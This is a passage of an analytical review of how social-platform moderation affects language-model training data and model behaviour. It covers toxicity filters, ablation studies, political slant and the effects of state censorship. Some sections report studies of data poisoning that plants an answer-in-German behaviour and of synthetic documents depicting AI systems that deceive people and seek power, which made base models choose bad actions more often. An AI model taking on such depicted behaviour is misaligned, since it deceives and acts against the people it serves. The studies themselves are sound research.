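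In the later audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). The slur list showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5 and 5.7 per cent respectively. The sexual word list flagged 99.3 per cent of mentions of Central Americans, while the classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1 per cent.

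These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are better evidence of which filter removes such sentences than of how often ordinary writing about a group is removed. The figure for Central Americans is so extreme that it may come from a small number of similar pages. The annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged content they read, which suggests that the filters made many mistakes. But there were only two annotators, and their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

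Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, avoided this selection problem by using text labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. They tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, and calculated how often each wrongly flagged acceptable text about a group. They then divided that rate by the service's error rate for all acceptable text, so a ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags text about that group more often than it does overall. The ratio was generally above 1 for seven of the nine groups, the exceptions being straight people and Christians.

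The services tended to wrongly flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. Most of these services are built to check posts or chatbot replies, so the results apply most directly to developers who also use one to filter training text, as many have done with Perspective.

For some kinds of language, quality filters may be a bigger problem than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) applied Dolma's filters to example sentences containing queer slang and tested a small model trained on that corpus. The model was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This suggests that the quality filters had removed more of the slang than the toxicity filters had, although rare words could both score badly and be hard to predict for other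 reasons.

A developer's filter can also cancel the effect of a platform's decision to stop removing harmless posts. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10 per cent of the harmless posts in some dialect, and a developer's filter wrongly removes 10 per cent of the rest. The corpus then gets 81 per cent of them, or 90 per cent if the platform stops making mistakes. But if the platform and the developer use the same classifier with the same cut-off, both wrongly remove the same posts, and the corpus gets 90 per cent whether or not the platform stops removing them.

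## What toxic training text does to a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict its corpus, so a more toxic corpus should produce a more toxic base model. Experiments broadly confirm this. They also suggest that a model trained only on mild text is worse at recognising abuse and may comply with harmful requests more often. The amount of toxic text needed to change a model is much less certain.

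### Why researchers train matched models

Comparing released models takes little work but proves little about the effect of training data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 image generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of pictures that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. More unsafe training images could explain the rise, but the models also differ in design and size, and some developers keep their training data secret. The effect of training data is even harder to isolate in chatbots because each has also had its own post-training.

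An ablation avoids this problem, but it is hard to change only one thing about a corpus. Deleting toxic documents also shrinks the corpus, which alone may change the model's behavior. Researchers can replace the deleted documents with others, but then the corpus contains more of something else.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that deleting toxic documents also removes some text about groups vulnerable to discrimination. A model trained on the remaining text might produce less abuse about these groups simply because that text mentions them less.

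Chance also affects a model's behavior. The random seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training documents. Two models trained on identical text with different seeds will behave slightly differently, so a small gap between two single runs may come from the seeds rather than the text.

### Five toxicity filters

Longpre and colleagues' 2023 study is still the most detailed study of toxicity filters. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the text. Every model trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so models given filtered text trained for as long as those given unfiltered text, but on fewer distinct documents. The team could afford to run each experiment only once.

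Three tests measured toxic output by having each model continue short prompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective. Two of them took prompts from web text, one using toxic prompts and the other harmless ones. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the prompt counted as a failure if any continuation scored 0.5 or more. The third test used prompts about gender, race and religion and measured the share of all continuations that were toxic.

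To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful and harmless text, then tested how well it could tell the two apart. They also gave the models a broad set of question-answering tests. The table shows the results for C4 in per cent. The last three columns are changes relative to the unfiltered model. "Toxic output" is the average of the three prompt tests.

| Documents removed | Data left | Harmless prompts that failed | Toxic output | Recognition | Question answering |
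|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 97.7 | 41.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9 | 40.3 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8 | 34.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8 | 30.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8 | 19.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2 | 49.6 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

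The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed two fifths of the corpus. Even then, a fifth of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. On the Pile, the same filter reduced toxic output by only 31.1 per cent.

The inverse filter, in the last row, removed the mildest documents. The model trained with it was more toxic, but also recognised toxicity better than the unfiltered model or any model trained with the other toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers who want a model to detect abuse, as a moderation tool must, to keep toxic text and filter out some of the mildest documents.

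Most of the loss in recognition came from difficult examples. With the strictest filter, the score on the hardest set fell from 84.2 to 75.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Scores on two of the other sets each fell by less than 2 points.

The team also tried the list of obscene words originally used to filter C4. It removed 21 per cent of the data and cut toxic output by 25.6 per cent. Perspective with a cut-off of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction by removing only 14 per cent of the data.

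One weakness is that Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' output, the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues object to. The recognition tests avoid this problem because their labels come from other datasets.

### Why did a quality filter raise toxic output?

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with the quality classifier that Google had used for PaLM and GLaM, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Average question-answering scores rose at all four cut-offs, by 0.7 to 2.5 per cent. A quality filter that left 73 per cent of the data raised the score by 1.2 per cent, while a toxicity filter that left 76 per cent lowered it by 2.0 per cent, so it is less likely that the toxicity filters hurt question answering only by shrinking the corpus.

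Quality filtering unexpectedly raised toxic output by 7.3 to 11.1 per cent. This may be partly because highly toxic documents tended to score well for quality, so removing low-quality text increased their share of the corpus. But an inverse filter, which removed the highest-quality text, also raised toxic output, by 9.7 per cent. If high-scoring toxic documents were the whole cause, removing them should have lowered toxic output, and the team did not explain why it rose.

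The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because the paper gives two different sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model. In the set listed with the toxicity filters, 3.9 per cent of continuations of the prompts about gender, race and religion were toxic, compared with 3.4 per cent in the set listed with the quality filters. Measured against the first set, quality filtering raised toxic output by only about 3 to 6 per cent, and the inverse filter raised it by about 4 per cent.

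All five quality-filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on harmless prompts. Each comparison uses the same unfiltered model, so if that model was unusually mild by chance, all five would look worse. The model with the lightest toxicity filter failed on 41.9 per cent of these prompts, almost the same rate as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model's result probably was not due to chance. I think quality filtering did raise toxic output, but by an uncertain amount.

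### Rewriting, deleting and a matched control

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment that controlled better for the amount of text. BabyLM is a research challenge to train models on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. Its corpus includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children, yet classifiers labelled 3.39 per cent of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

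The researchers trained a model on the original corpus and on three altered versions:

- In one, Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, rewrote the toxic sentences to keep their meaning without the abuse. The researchers discarded the few sentences it couldn't fix.
- In another, they deleted all the toxic sentences.
- In the control, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences.

They measured bias rather than toxic output, by giving a model stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a text and counting how often it preferred the stereotypical one. An unbiased model would prefer each version half the time.

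Deleting the toxic sentences clearly reduced bias and slightly reduced general language ability. Deleting harmless sentences reduced ability by about as much but reduced bias less, so the loss of text explains the lower ability but only part of the drop in bias.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that removing toxicity itself drives the improvement, but their control rules out only the amount of text as another explanation. Toxic sentences probably mention women and ethnic or religious groups more often than random harmless ones, and the bias tests cover these kinds of groups. Deleting harmless sentences about the same groups would have been a stricter test.

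The rewritten corpus comes closer to holding the topic fixed, and training on it reduced bias surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that Llama may have added its own biases to the text. Much of the benefit of deletion may also have come from removing statements about these groups, whether or not the wording was abusive, since rewriting can make a stereotype polite without removing it.

The researchers chose such a small model because training it takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, a standard language model from 2018. To check that it was a fair substitute, they applied existing methods for reducing bias to both models and compared the changes in bias and ability. The correlation was 0.98, which is encouraging but probably overstates the agreement, because the statistical technique weights the two changes to maximize the correlation and there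 were only about eight changes to compare. The check also covered only methods that alter trained models, not ones that alter the corpora.

Both models fill in missing words, whereas chatbots continue text, so the result may not apply to chatbots. The team repeated an experiment on gender balance with four random seeds and got similar results, but it did not repeat the toxicity experiment. It recommends using models this small to explore ideas that researchers should then test on larger ones.

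### Larger models trained on safer text

The larger experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern unsafe text, a broader category than toxic text because it also includes advice on fraud or hacking. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. It rated documents for risk from 0 to 5 and tested several ways of dealing with the risky ones. It then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after ordinary safety training and further training on maths problems.

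| Training text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 per cent |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8 per cent |
| With moderately unsafe documents rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6 per cent |
| With examples of refusals added | 25.1 per cent |
| With moral education added | 20.0 per cent |

Training on only the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In a follow-up with models of the same size, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that training on safe text alone produced the least safe base models under normal use. These models had no later training, so later training cannot be the only reason they were less safe.

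These results are consistent with the finding that toxicity filters reduce toxic output, because a model can write politely while explaining how to steal a password. Stricter moderation on a platform might therefore make a model less abusive without making it safer in other ways.

It is harder to tell which change produced the improvements in the table. The team generated 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, much of it in new formats such as conversations between parents and children. The better models were therefore trained on less unsafe text and also on different kinds of text, including explicit lessons about harm. No platform produces similar text by changing its rules.

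In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the lightly moderated forum 4chan to a fixed amount of clean training text. The base model produced more toxic text and also became better at recognising toxicity. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to rewrite a hate speech dataset, then further trained other models on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, an older model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42 to 18 per cent. The method also reduced toxic output in three models with about 7 billion parameters.

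That study gives limited evidence about pretraining, since the models had already learned from their original corpora. Its evaluation is also circular, because it used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the least toxic rewrites and to score the trained models.

It may not be necessary to delete or rewrite whole documents. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a way to estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppress their influence during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic than uncensored ones. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes further training of a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included Reddit posts. One version of the method penalises the model for predicting clearly toxic tokens but still lets it read them as context. The aim is for the model to recognise abuse without becoming more likely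 to produce it.

Such methods could let a developer collect a platform's most abusive posts without teaching a model to imitate them. Many developers still use simpler filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining, and leaves detection of specific harms for future models.

### How the effect grows with the dose

If the effect of toxic text grew linearly with its amount, researchers could measure the effect of a large change and scale it down to estimate that of a small one. The clearest test of this used images rather than text. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image generator on corpora of about 8 million pictures, with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to provoke unsafe output.

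| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output | Rise per added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 16.6 per cent | |
| 1.2 per cent | 20.6 per cent | 3.3 points |
| 5.0 per cent | 25.5 per cent | 1.3 points |
| 9.6 per cent | 26.4 per cent | 0.2 points |

The first unsafe images had the largest effect, and beyond 5 per cent more of them made little difference. The team fitted the results with a type of curve that biologists use for the effects of drugs, called a Hill curve. Its general form is

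q(p) = q₀ + A · pʰ / (kʰ + pʰ)

Here p is the unsafe share of the training images, and q is the unsafe share of the output. The value of q when no training images are unsafe is q₀, A is the maximum rise in q above q₀, k is the value of p that produces half that rise, and h controls the shape of the curve. On such a curve, a platform's rule change would matter more to a developer with a very clean corpus than to one whose corpus already contained a lot of unsafe material.

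Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters more. They put the same 96,000 unsafe images into corpora of 8 million and 1 million. With the larger corpus, 20.6 per cent of output was unsafe, compared with 26.2 per cent with the smaller, so the share mattered more. This supports using the toxic share of a corpus, T, to describe the dose, at least for large corpora.

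Unsafe training data may affect text models differently from image models. In the image experiment, about 1 per cent of the output on ordinary prompts was unsafe, however much unsafe data the model was trained on. In the C4 experiments, filtering the training data halved the failure rate on harmless prompts.

A larger share of toxic text may not always have a larger effect on a model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on a mix of clean examples and "poisoned" ones, which led it to answer in German. With the size of the training set fixed, German answers became more common as the poisoned share grew, and then less common. In one run, 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced German answers 92 per cent of the time. The size of the training set also mattered. Fine-tuning on artificial examples is very different from pretraining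 on posts, but the result is a reason not to assume that the effect of toxic text grows in proportion to its share.

The C4 results also show that the share of toxic text in a corpus doesn't fully predict how toxic a model's output will be. In the unfiltered corpus, 24.2 per cent of the data scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Removing everything above 0.95 lowered that share to 22.4 per cent, and toxic output did not change. Removing the mildest documents raised it to 26.2 per cent, and toxic output rose by 15.6 per cent. The two shifts were similar in size, and chance may explain some of the difference in their effects, but losing mild text seems to matter in its own right. Removing Wikipedia, about 2 per cent of the Pile, raised toxic output by 4.2 per cent.

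If this holds for social platforms, a model could become more toxic because polite users left, even if the remaining users wrote as before.

Timing may matter as well. In the experiments by Sam and colleagues, base models were safest under normal use when the rewritten text and refusals were introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, rather than from the start. The same posts could therefore affect two models differently, depending on whether the posts were in the main mix or in a late stage, as Olmo 3's Reddit-based questions were.

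### Can these experiments detect a small shift?

Most of these experiments remove or add a whole class of text, whereas a change in a platform's rules shifts the training mix by only 0.007 to 1 percentage point in the examples worked out earlier. An experiment that halves toxic output by discarding 39 per cent of a corpus is therefore weak evidence of what such a small shift would do.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing the most toxic 2.3 per cent of C4 had no measurable effect on toxic output, while removing the most toxic 0.9 per cent of the Pile lowered it by 1.9 per cent. They also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing the "social" category, 1.2 per cent of the data, raised toxic output by 0.4 per cent. That category consists of chat logs, emails, subtitles, parliamentary debates and posts from the technology forum Hacker News, so it is a poor stand-in for X or Reddit.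 Removing web pages that Reddit users had voted for, 6.9 per cent of the data, lowered toxic output by 5.2 per cent and the ability to recognise toxic text by 1.5 per cent.

None of these changes is much larger than the noise. The two sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model differ by about 4.5 per cent on the combined measure of toxic output, although they should describe the same model.

The C4 results still allow a rough upper estimate. Toxic output rose fastest with the inverse filter, by almost 8 per cent for each percentage point added to the share of text scoring above 0.5. At that rate, a shift of 0.04 percentage points, the example for a corpus with 2 per cent social text, would raise toxic output by about 0.3 per cent, which is too little to detect with one run per corpus. A shift of 1 percentage point, possible only if a platform supplied about half the corpus, might raise it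 by 8 per cent, or by about 1.4 per cent at the average rate for the filter that removed everything above 0.5.

The image experiment had a similar result, with better evidence of how much results vary by chance, since a second seed reproduced the main results to within 0.4 points. Raising the share of unsafe images from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent increased unsafe output by 1.6 points, clearly more than the difference between seeds. But between 1.2 and 5 per cent, each added percentage point of unsafe images increased unsafe output by 1.3 points, so a shift of 0.04 percentage points would add only 0.05 points, well below 0.4.

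The closest test of a one-percentage-point shift in a larger language model used text about AI rather than toxic text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They added about 1 per cent of artificial documents to one model's corpus, in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave, and a similar amount to another's, in which AI systems behave well. They asked the base models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations.

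| Documents added | Bad choices in situations like those in the documents | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 per cent about AI misbehaving | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 1 per cent about AI behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

A one-point shift can therefore have a very large effect or almost none. The original corpus may already have contained so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more made little difference, as with the image generator beyond 5 per cent. The added text was also far more focused than a platform's posts would be, with thousands of documents for each situation in the first column of results. The team reports how much results varied between wordings of the questions, but not between seeds.

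The documents about misbehaviour had an effect only in situations like those they described. Toxic posts may work the same way. If so, the toxic share of a whole corpus could hide a much larger share on one subject. Suppose that text about a small minority makes up one token in 10,000, and that one platform supplies a fifth of that text. If a new rule raises the hostile share of the platform's posts about the group from 10 to 30 per cent, the hostile share of all the training text about the group rises by 4 points, but the toxic share of the whole corpus rises by only 0.0004 points.

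None of the toxicity experiments tests a change like this. Longpre and colleagues used prompts that cover gender, race and religion together, so a change in how a model writes about one small group would barely affect the average.

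## Effects on political opinions and reasoning

A rule change can alter a platform's text without making it more or less toxic. If one political group leaves, or moderators remove arguments along with insults, a different mix of opinions remains. Changes to ranking also affect which posts spread. Experiments show that such differences can affect a model's political answers and its reasoning, but most tested much larger differences than a rule change is likely to produce.

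### Posts from one political side

The best-known experiment on political opinion used small models from 2019, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They used six collections of text, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. Each source had a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection, though the Reddit "centre" consisted of forums that were not about politics. Each Reddit collection contained roughly 800,000 to 950,000 posts. The team first removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful, so the results should mostly reflect opinions rather than abuse.

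The researchers measured each model's politics with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It produces an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, both between −10 and 10. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, which another model classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

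Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, from moderately conservative to moderately liberal. Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for news. The 6-point shift is hard to reconcile with the 1.60 average, because it alone would bring the average for three Reddit collections to at least 2.0. The average may include other runs, or shifts in opposite directions may cancel out.

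The team also split each collection at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump became president. Models trained on the later text were mostly further from the political centre. Comparing the same kinds of sources at two times resembles a before-and-after study of a rule change, but the news and the users also changed, and the later left-leaning Reddit collection had more than twice as many posts as the earlier one (558,125 against 237,525).

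Political text also affected how well RoBERTa detected hate speech after further training on labelled examples. The versions trained on left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit posts had almost the same overall accuracy, at 88.8 and 88.3 per cent, but their scores differed more when broken down by the target of the hate speech.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning Reddit |
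|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models are better at detecting hate against dominant groups. For the Reddit models, this is true of hate against white people but not of hate against men. A platform that moderated with a model trained on its own old posts could let through more abuse of some groups than of others because of the slant in those posts.

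A realistic rule change would not produce differences this large. Each model was trained on text from only one side, repeated up to 20 times, whereas a platform that changes its rules usually keeps users from both sides. The left-leaning Reddit collection contained about 35 million tokens. Mixed into the 5.9 trillion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3, it would make up about 6 tokens in every million. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pick up opinions from posts that aren't toxic, but it doesn't measure how much a small shift in a large corpus would matter.

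### Political content in larger models

Newer work covers larger models but does not retrain them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the training data of Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, excluding code and mathematics. They used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of pretraining documents leaned left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

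The team then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides and compared their answers with the documents' positions on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. The team stresses that this does not show that the documents caused the answers. Positions in the four pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own.

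These figures help show how much a rule change might matter. Suppose one platform supplies 2 per cent of the documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus, and a new rule doubles the right-leaning share of its documents from 10 to 20 per cent, with an equal drop in the neutral share. Right-leaning documents would rise from 2.17 to 2.37 per cent of the corpus, and the ratio of left to right would fall from 1.77 to 1.62. The difference between Olmo 3's corpus and Pythia's, which has a ratio of 2.55, is much larger than this change, yet both corpora lean the same way on all eight issues.

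I therefore expect that even this drastic change would leave a model on the same side of most issues, though it might answer some questions less firmly. The overall ratio is also a poor guide to individual issues. Pythia had the most left-leaning pretraining corpus of the three models, but was the only one that slightly favoured restricting migration, though this result may not mean much because it gave many invalid answers. Still, a moderation rule about one subject could have a larger effect on a model's answers about that subject, as with toxic posts about a small group.

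### Popular posts and weaker reasoning

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether something similar happens to language models. They took a collection of a million public Twitter posts and defined "junk" in two ways:

- By popularity and length, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such interactions.
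- By quality, junk posts contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam or boasts about a perfect life. The control posts were accurate or thoughtful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts, and agreed with human annotators on 76 per cent of a sample.

Every training set had about 1.22 million tokens, so a model trained on junk could be compared with one trained on the same amount of better Twitter text. The four main models, all already post-trained, were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. After training each model on the Twitter text, the team trained it on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The baseline received the same instruction training but no Twitter text.

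The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The science test consists of school-level questions with an instruction to reason step by step. The long-text test requires the model to find and combine information in about 4,000 tokens. Higher scores are better on both tests. The harm score measures how far the model goes along with harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Share of junk | Science (popularity) | Long text (popularity) | Harm (popularity) | Science (quality) | Long text (quality) | Harm (quality) |
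|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| 80 per cent | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| 50 per cent | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| 20 per cent | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| 0 per cent | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| No Twitter text | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

Training on large amounts of short, popular posts lowered the science score by 15 points and the long-text score by 19 compared with the control. When these posts made up only 20 per cent of the training set, the scores hardly differed from the control's. Posts classed as junk because of their low quality clearly lowered both scores only when they made up the whole set.

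The other models were less sensitive on the science test. Short, popular posts lowered the score by 4.5 points for the larger Qwen2.5, 6.7 for the smaller one and 3.9 for Qwen3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost about 5 points on a version of the test without step-by-step reasoning. That experiment had no control, so some of the loss may come from training on Twitter text of any kind.

The damaged model gave no reasoning for about three quarters of the science questions it got wrong, compared with 30 per cent for a model trained on posts that were short but not selected for popularity. When the team selected posts by popularity alone, the science score was 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than after training on ignored ones. Selecting by length alone produced a gap of 10.0 points.

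It isn't clear why popularity matters so much, because the two sets of posts also differed in other ways. The short, popular posts were more negative in tone, and the long, ignored ones contained more duplicates.

The paper's results on personality are less convincing. Training on short, popular posts raised Llama's score for psychopathy on a questionnaire from 2.2 to 75.7, but training on the control posts alone raised it to 39.7. The measure is hard to interpret when a small amount of ordinary Twitter text changes it so much.

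### How much did later training repair?

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained entirely on short, popular posts. They increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. They also tried training it on up to 2.4 million tokens of web text from C4. The instruction examples helped more, but neither method restored the original scores.

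| Test | Gap from the baseline before repair | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
| Long text | 22.9 points | 9.0 points |
| Harm | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

These repairs were tiny by a commercial developer's standards, so the gaps don't show that the damage is permanent. The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes a model's weights. At a tenth of the original rate, the gap between junk and control shrank from about 19 points to 4 on long text, but hardly changed on science questions answered without step-by-step reasoning.

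### Why this concerns ranking more than removal

The popularity experiment compares two selections from the same set of posts, and neither requires a moderator to remove anything. A platform's ranking system influences which posts collect 500 interactions but, as with demotion, this matters little to a developer who copies every post. Posts with more than 500 interactions made up 2.9 per cent of the tokens in Xing and colleagues' Twitter collection. If Twitter text were 2 per cent of a corpus, these posts would be about 0.06 per cent of it.

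A developer would have to deliberately choose popular posts and train on little else to approach the harmful proportions in the experiment. One might do something like this by using likes as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did with votes on Reddit links for GPT-2. Ranking could also change the stored text over time if users learn that short, provocative posts get more attention, but the experiment does not test this.

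The quality definition is closer to moderation because it includes misinformation and spam, which platforms often have rules against. When X dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation, more such posts could stay up. But Llama's reasoning was no worse after training on 80 per cent low-quality posts than on none, so a rise of a few percentage points in one platform's low-quality posts would probably not measurably affect the model's reasoning.

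### Text under state control

Studies of censorship and propaganda come closer to testing the whole path from a platform's rules to a model's answers. Yang and Roberts compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia, two encyclopedias with very different rules. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error.

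They measured a word's associations with the formula

s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, p) over p in A − mean of cos(t, q) over q in B

Here t is the embedding of a word such as "democracy", A is a set of positive words such as "stability", and B is a set of negative words such as "chaos". The cosine (cos) of two embeddings is higher when they point in more similar directions, so a higher s means more positive associations. The Baidu scores were 0.50 standard deviations lower than Wikipedia's for words about democracy, 0.62 lower for freedom and 1.05 higher for the Chinese Communist Party. With a general list of positive and negative words, the difference for freedom disappeared but the other two remained.

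The researchers also trained classifiers to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, using the same labelled examples but different embeddings. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the Baidu version gave more negative ratings to headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and protest. It marked as negative a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan did. The gaps were at least 50 per cent smaller with the most accurate of the three types of classifier than with the simplest.

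Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because it also influences who becomes an editor and what editors know. Baidu Baike was also 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia. The two platforms had followed different rules for years, so the difference is probably much greater than one rule change would cause.

Zhang and Zhu found that after China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, people outside the block also contributed less, because they had fewer readers. A platform that demotes a group's posts might likewise discourage people from writing them, even if it deletes nothing.

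Waight and colleagues, who studied larger language models, found that state-coordinated text made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in their corpus, but as much as 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

Commercial models had probably been trained on state media text too. Given the first half of a distinctive state media phrase, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. Nine people compared commercial models' answers without knowing the language of each prompt, and rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

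The extra pretraining on state media also affected answers in other languages, especially in languages with similar writing systems. Across 37 countries where one language is dominant, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This last result is only a correlation, and such countries differ in many other ways.

Comparing models from different countries has a similar problem. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, its languages and the moderation of its output, and that these effects are hard to separate.

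### How a platform differs from a state

Like a state, a private platform can influence a model without the developer's cooperation by shaping the text it is trained on. Both can remove what people write about a subject and discourage them from writing about it. But the comparison is much weaker in three respects.

One is scale. A platform that supplied 2 per cent of a corpus's documents would have to give 82 per cent of them a new slant to shift the corpus by the 1.64 percentage points that Waight and colleagues found for state media. Even if it supplied half of all documents about political leaders, it would have to slant 48 per cent of those it supplied to match the 24 per cent share.

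The gap may be smaller in languages with little text online. State media account for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. A platform that dominated the web in such a language might have a similar share, and a change in its moderation rules could then affect models far more than it would in English.

A state can also coordinate what people publish. When many outlets print the same script, its phrases and opinions repeat in a model's training data unless the developer removes the duplicates. Users of a social platform, however, write in their own words and argue with one another, so a rule that lets one group post more may also bring in more replies from its opponents. The documents in Waight and colleagues' training experiment mostly pushed in the same direction, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about what a looser platform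 rule would do.

The last difference is that a state can enforce its censorship by law. A user banned from a platform can usually post on another site, where a crawler may still find the text, but a state can block that site or punish the author. China also regulates the models themselves, requiring AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. A private platform cannot impose such a requirement on other companies' models.

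## Whether later training cancels the effect

Most people use a model only after post-training. If a platform's new rules make a corpus slightly ruder, post-training may remove the difference before any user sees it. This is the most serious objection to the propagation claim because it could be right even if the first three premises are true.

Researchers can test premise 4 by giving identical post-training to base models trained on different text and checking how much of the difference between them remains. In experiments, the difference has sometimes persisted, sometimes disappeared and sometimes reversed.

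### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li and colleagues report the clearest reversal. Adding 4chan posts to the training text made their base models more toxic. They suspected that it would also make the models easier to correct, because a model trained on little abusive text may not represent abuse clearly.

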